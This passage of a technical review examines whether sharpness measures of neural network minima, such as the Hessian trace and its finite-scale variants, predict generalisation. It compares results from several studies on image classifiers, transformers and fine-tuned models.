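Sharpness measures did best overall, and researchers have since cited this result as support for flatness. It supports the trace less strongly, because the measures based on random perturbations, which are the most closely related to the trace, did worse than those based on worst-case perturbations. All four sharpness measures also did poorly in some cases. For example, when only the dropout rate changed, three of the four had a negative τ.

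Jiang and colleagues also tried to explain the gap. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much information a measure still gives about the gap once up to two of the features that differ between networks are known. The best sharpness measure scored 0.054, about the same as the true gap with noise of 5 percentage points added (0.050). This is weak evidence that sharpness affects the gap, because the five other features could be driving both.

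Averages over thousands of networks can also hide consistent failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 of Jiang and colleagues' measures and reported that each always predicted the wrong direction of change under at least one set of training conditions. Some measures were fairly robust over 90% of the conditions on one of two image sets, but none was robust on both.

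Five years later Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, reached a similar conclusion by changing one training setting at a time. They trained ResNet-50 on clothing images and tracked the path norm, a measure of weight size that does not change when the layers are rescaled. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from about 0.1 to at least 100,000 at small sample sizes, but test error barely changed. A PAC-Bayes measure varied less, but it took nearly the same values on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is far harder than handwritten digits. A measure that doesn't reflect such a large difference in difficulty can still rank networks trained on one dataset, but it doesn't explain why they generalise.

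### Transformers and fine-tuned networks

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether the results hold for larger networks, especially transformers. They used adaptive sharpness, which scales perturbations as the adaptive trace does, so the rescaling objection does not apply. Their main figures show worst-case sharpness within a small box, and their appendix also gives average-case sharpness, which at the smallest perturbation sizes they tried is close to a constant times the adaptive trace.

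They computed each measure twice, once on the trained network and once after dividing its output scores on each example by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of overall confidence. The table gives Kendall's τ between average-case adaptive sharpness and test error, at the smallest perturbation size for each group. A positive value means that flatter networks tended to have lower test error.

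| Networks | τ as trained | τ with normalised scores |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | −0.55 | 0.46 |
| Vision transformers pretrained on a larger image set | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image–text model, mostly fine-tuned on ImageNet | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on sentence pairs | −0.34 | −0.35 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | −0.36 | 0.18 |
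| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | −0.45 | −0.11 |

In five of the six rows, the networks as trained show either almost no relationship or a negative one, in which flatter networks do worse. Normalising the scores makes the correlation positive in the first row, even though the 56 networks and their test errors (21.8% to 37.2%) are unchanged. Much of the negative correlation there therefore seems to come from confidence. The normalised value of 0.46 is the best result for flatness in the table, but the paper's summary relies on the worst-case measure and gives this result little weight. Normalisation does not help with the pretrained or fine-tuned networks.

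The 50 copies of BERT differ only in their random seed and have almost the same test error on ordinary sentence pairs, so there is little difference for any measure to predict. Their errors differ much more on a test set built to catch models that rely on shallow rules of thumb. On one part of that set, the error ranged from 45% to 95%, and τ was −0.46 with normalised scores, which is again the wrong sign.

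Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), the worst-case sharpness measure correlated strongly with test error, but the correlation broke down across ResNets with different augmentation. Among transformers, the correlation was not strongly positive even when augmentation was the same, and networks whose sharpness differed tenfold could have the same test error.

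They trace much of this to the learning rate. In both kinds of network, higher learning rates went with lower sharpness. A high learning rate usually helps when training a ResNet from scratch, so flatter networks tend to have lower test error. When fine-tuning CLIP, a high learning rate damages features learned from a much larger dataset and reduces accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image, so flatter networks tend to have higher test error on those images. On a set of unusually hard photographs, τ between average-case sharpness and test error reached −0.67 for the CLIP networks as trained. One would expect this pattern if sharpness reflects the learning rate and it is the learning rate that affects test error.

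The right measure also depends on the data, as a small model shows. Each coefficient β_i is the product of two weights, u_i and v_i, as in the two-weight network. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally spread, and each pair of weights is rescaled to balance it, the trace is proportional to the sum of |β_i| and the top eigenvalue to the largest |β_i|. A small sum is a good sign when only a few coefficients should be non-zero, and a small maximum when all of them matter about equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such models on a task where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The τ between the balanced trace and test loss reached about 0.8, and the top eigenvalue could move in the opposite direction to the trace.

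The usual adaptive trace would have been a poor choice for this task. It is proportional to the sum of β_i², so it is smaller for two coefficients of ½ than for a single coefficient of 1, although the sum of |β_i| is the same.

### Sharpness together with complexity

A possible reply is that sharpness was never meant to predict test error by itself. The PAC-Bayes bound includes both the trace and a penalty for how far training has moved the weights, so a flat network with very large weights need not generalise. Jiang and colleagues combined the two in a single formula and found that dropping the length of the weight vector made little difference. In June 2026, Cheng and colleagues argued that the fixed formula may have been the problem, and tested sharpness and complexity as a pair.

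They trained 590 networks in twelve settings. Eight used CIFAR-10, with ResNet18 or VGG13, with or without batch normalisation, and with SGD or AdamW. The other four used CIFAR-100, with a WideResNet trained by SGD or a vision transformer (ViT) trained by AdamW, with or without normalisation layers. Within each setting they varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They kept the 455 networks whose training loss was at most 0.01, between 24 and 58 per setting.

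The sixteen metric pairs come from four measures of each kind. The sharpness measures are the adaptive trace, the top eigenvalue of the same rescaled Hessian, and a finite-scale version of each with s = 0.5. The complexity measures are

- the parameter norm, which is the length of the weight vector,
- the path norm,
- the product of the layers' largest singular values,
- the function norm, which is the overall size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's mean score.

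Only the parameter norm changes when one rescales the layers.

To judge a pair, they look for networks that are lower on both measures than another network. The lower one should then have the smaller generalisation gap, which they define as test loss minus training loss. Suppose there are four networks:

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
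| R | 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |

P is lower than Q on both measures, and P, Q and R are all lower than S, which gives four usable comparisons. The other two pairs are unusable because R is sharper than P and Q but less complex. Q should have a smaller gap than S but does not, so the contradiction rate is one in four, or 25%. Random measures would give about 50%. Cheng and colleagues also fit the gap as a weighted sum of the two measures and report R², the share of the variation in the gap that the fit accounts for.

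The table gives the contradiction rate for the trace paired with the parameter norm and the function norm. "BN" stands for batch normalisation and "LN" for layer normalisation.

| Setting | Parameter norm, adaptive trace | Parameter norm, finite-scale trace | Function norm, adaptive trace | Function norm, finite-scale trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SGD | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, SGD | 13.4% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 2.8% |
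| ResNet18 without BN, SGD | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without BN, SGD | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet, SGD | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| ViT, AdamW | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| WideResNet without BN, SGD | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| ViT without LN, AdamW | 24.5% | 39.5% | 16.7% | 12.8% |

The scale of the perturbation makes the largest difference. For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, replacing the adaptive trace with its finite-scale version raised R² from 0.21 to 0.68. For VGG13 without batch normalisation, the same change raised R² from 0.42 to 0.72, but the fit then gave the parameter norm a negative coefficient, so larger norms went with smaller gaps, the opposite of what the two-factor account predicts.

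The adaptive trace alone predicted worse than chance. It ranked 55% to 63% of the pairs wrongly in the four CIFAR-10 settings with SGD, and 84.8% in the ViT setting. The finite-scale trace alone ranked 13% to 21% of the CIFAR-10 pairs wrongly, and 5.8% of the pairs for the WideResNet.

### How many pairs the rate covers

The contradiction rate ignores every pair on which the two measures disagree. The tables do not show how many such pairs there are, but readers can calculate their share from the single-measure results and the contradiction rate. If sharpness is wrong on a share a of all pairs, complexity on a share b, and both on a share x, then the measures agree on a share 1 − a − b + 2x, and the contradiction rate is x / (1 − a − b + 2x).

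The 30 ResNet18 networks trained with SGD form 435 pairs. The adaptive trace and the function norm agree on only 84 pairs, and are wrong on 1 of those. The finite-scale trace and the function norm agree on 273, and are wrong on 4. The contradiction rates are similar, at 1.2% and 1.5%, but the finite-scale trace agrees with the function norm on more than three times as many pairs. The results are roughly the same in the other three CIFAR-10 settings with SGD. The adaptive trace agrees with the function norm on 15% to 34% of the pairs, and the finite-scale trace on 58% to 74%.

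### Why a larger perturbation may predict better

Confidence is one likely reason. An example is a classifier with a single weight w, the logistic loss and one training example x = 1, so its margin is w. The table compares the finite-scale trace with half the adaptive trace, which is its limit for small s.

| Margin | Half the adaptive trace | Finite-scale trace, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
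| 5 | 0.083 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.0023 | 0.25 |

As the margin grows from 2 to 10, the adaptive trace falls about 90-fold, while the finite-scale trace hardly changes. Noise of this size occasionally makes the weight negative, and a confident classifier is then wrong and has a high loss. At still larger margins the finite-scale trace rises. Unlike the adaptive trace, it is therefore not lower simply because a network's training loss is closer to zero.

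The same effect may make the function norm look more predictive than it is. Cheng and colleagues measure the gap in loss, not in error rate, and a network with larger output scores has a higher loss on each test example it gets wrong. The function norm measures the size of those scores, so it should correlate with the loss gap even among networks that make the same number of mistakes. Repeating the analysis with error rates would show how much of its predictive success remains.

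This could also partly explain why Andriushchenko and colleagues got such different results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With random noise at 0.4 times the size of each weight, they found τ = −0.31 with test error. The finite-scale trace of Cheng and colleagues misordered 13.3% of pairs, which corresponds to τ = 0.73 with the loss gap. The two groups also varied different settings, with Andriushchenko and colleagues changing the data augmentation and the strength of SAM, and Cheng and colleagues changing the batch size, weight decay and momentum.

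The choice between the trace and the top eigenvalue mattered much less in most pairings. With VGG13 without batch normalisation and the parameter norm, the contradiction rates were 61.0% for the adaptive trace and 59.0% for the top eigenvalue. For the finite-scale versions, they were 3.0% and 5.6%. But on their own, the finite-scale trace was clearly better than the finite-scale eigenvalue, with 13.3% wrong pairs against 26.9% for ResNet18 and 26.6% against 55.3% for the ViT. In the trace version, s = 0.5 applies to each weight separately, whereas in the eigenvalue version it is the total relative length over all the weights. With ten million weights, the trace version's perturbation is therefore about 3,000 times as long.

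### Pooled networks and the remaining failures

Pairing the trace with the parameter norm worked well within one architecture but failed when Cheng and colleagues pooled networks from different settings. Across the four CIFAR-10 settings with SGD, the finite-scale trace had a contradiction rate of 29.9% when paired with the parameter norm and 2.1% with the function norm. For a pool of 223 networks from six settings and two datasets, the rates were 30.7% and 2.7%.

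The function norm accounts for most of the predictive power of the two measures in these pools. In the pool of 223 networks, the function norm alone had an R² of 0.85, the finite-scale trace alone had 0.04, and the two together had 0.87. Together they still rank networks more reliably than the function norm alone, which misranked 10.2% of all pairs of networks, but they leave some pairs unranked. When the pool mixed networks trained with SGD and AdamW, the contradiction rate was only 6.6%, but R² dropped to 0.32.

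The function norm corrects the ordinary adaptive trace under SGD but not under AdamW. For ResNet18 with batch normalisation, the contradiction rate with the function norm was 1.2% under SGD and 44.1% under AdamW. With the finite-scale trace, the rate under AdamW was 3.6%.

Cheng and colleagues single out the WideResNet without batch normalisation as unexplained. The best of the sixteen pairs of measures there has a contradiction rate of 27.7%, and the function norm alone is wrong on 29.1% of the pairs of networks. For vision transformers with layer normalisation, the finite-scale trace works reasonably well, but the adaptive trace fails with either norm. Without layer normalisation, the finite-scale trace is worse than the adaptive trace when paired with the parameter norm. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measures would fix such cases or whether generalisation there depends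 on a third factor.

In practice, someone who wants to predict test error also has to fix the perturbation size s before seeing any test error. Larger values often did better among the sizes tested, and 0.5 suited most of these image classifiers, but the theory gives no reason to choose it.

### When the learned function or the data changes

The comparisons so far vary the training method on a fixed dataset. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) argue that sharpness mostly reflects the function a network has learned. They avoided the trace because of the rescaling symmetry and mainly used relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, which depends on how strongly each example's loss responds when all the weights are scaled up together.

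In one experiment, a small network had to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one. The circles were moved closer together in ten steps, and 100 networks were trained at each step. Every network classified all training and test points correctly, yet both measures of sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. Training on random labels also made the solutions sharper, much more so when measured by relative flatness, but these networks did worse on test data. A sharp solution can therefore mean that the network has memorised noise, or only that the classes lie close together.

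They then trained ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers on three image sets, with ten random seeds. For each seed, every version started from the same weights and was trained on the data in the same order. Weight decay, data augmentation and SAM typically led to sharper solutions than plain training, and often to better test accuracy and better-calibrated probabilities. Among the networks without regularisation, flatter ones had smaller gaps. Among those with augmentation and SAM, there was no such relationship. So the direction of the relationship depends on whether the comparison is within a training method or between methods, as it did for the CIFAR-10 ResNets of Andriushchenko and colleagues.

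Differences in the networks' confidence may again explain part of this pattern. Both measures shrink as the cross-entropy loss approaches zero, and regularisation usually keeps the loss from getting that low. The pattern resembles the weight-decay results Granziol reported in 2020, and the same caution applies to it.

Training on more data reliably improves generalisation, and it makes the solution sharper. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on datasets of different sizes and compared them all using the loss on the smallest dataset. To estimate the volume of each basin, they moved the weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights in each filter, and recorded how far they could go before the loss passed 0.1.

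On handwritten digits, a fully connected network trained on 60 examples reached 67.5% test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. When both basins were measured using the loss on the 60 examples, the less accurate network had a much larger one. The same held for CIFAR-10. The volume estimate is a poor guide to the trace, because in high dimensions the longest of the 500 distances dominates it. But the average distance was also shorter for the more accurate network, which corresponds to a larger finite-scale trace, at least if the loss is roughly quadratic.

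This gives a reason why small datasets lead to poor solutions. The good solution exists in the small dataset's landscape, but its basin is tiny and training lands in a larger one. Adding data shrinks all the basins, but those of the poor solutions shrink fastest, until the good solution's basin is the largest. For the digits, the longest distance fell by about a third for every tenfold increase in data.

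Fan and colleagues also found cases in which larger basins went with better generalisation. When they added wrongly labelled examples to the training set, the basins became smaller and test accuracy fell. With the data fixed, SAM and small batches led to larger basins and better generalisation. But in modular arithmetic, the basin shrank steadily while test accuracy rose and training loss barely changed. Larger datasets, which usually gave smaller basins, sometimes gave larger ones on modular arithmetic and a two-dimensional spiral task.

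The trace can therefore at best predict which of several solutions to one dataset will do better. When networks are trained on different amounts of data, the one with the smaller trace can have the higher test error. A small trace also cannot fully explain good generalisation, since the largest improvements in test error come with a sharper solution.

### What a successful penalty shows

Training methods that aim at a small trace have raised test accuracy in several experiments, including those of Liu, Wu and their colleagues. These results are evidence that penalising the trace helps, but of little else. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why such experiments cannot settle whether a measure explains generalisation. First, a penalty may make the loss harder to minimise, so if test accuracy doesn't improve, poor optimisation may be the cause. Second, ordinary training has implicit biases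 that nobody can switch off. If SGD lowers the trace anyway, adding a penalty may change nothing, even if the trace matters.

A success is equally hard to interpret, because a penalty rarely changes only its target. SAM is the clearest example. Fan and colleagues found that it led to larger basins, while Mason-Williams and colleagues found that it often led to sharper solutions, as measured by relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm. Both found that it improved test accuracy. If SAM helps whether or not the chosen measure falls, lowering that measure is not what causes the improvement. A fairer test would compare penalised and ordinary networks at the same training loss and report the trace of both at a stated perturbation size, which few of these experiments do.

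The gap is widest for large language models, which practitioners often adapt with LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to seek flat minima when training with LoRA, and notes that researchers have barely examined whether sharpness and generalisation are related in this setting.
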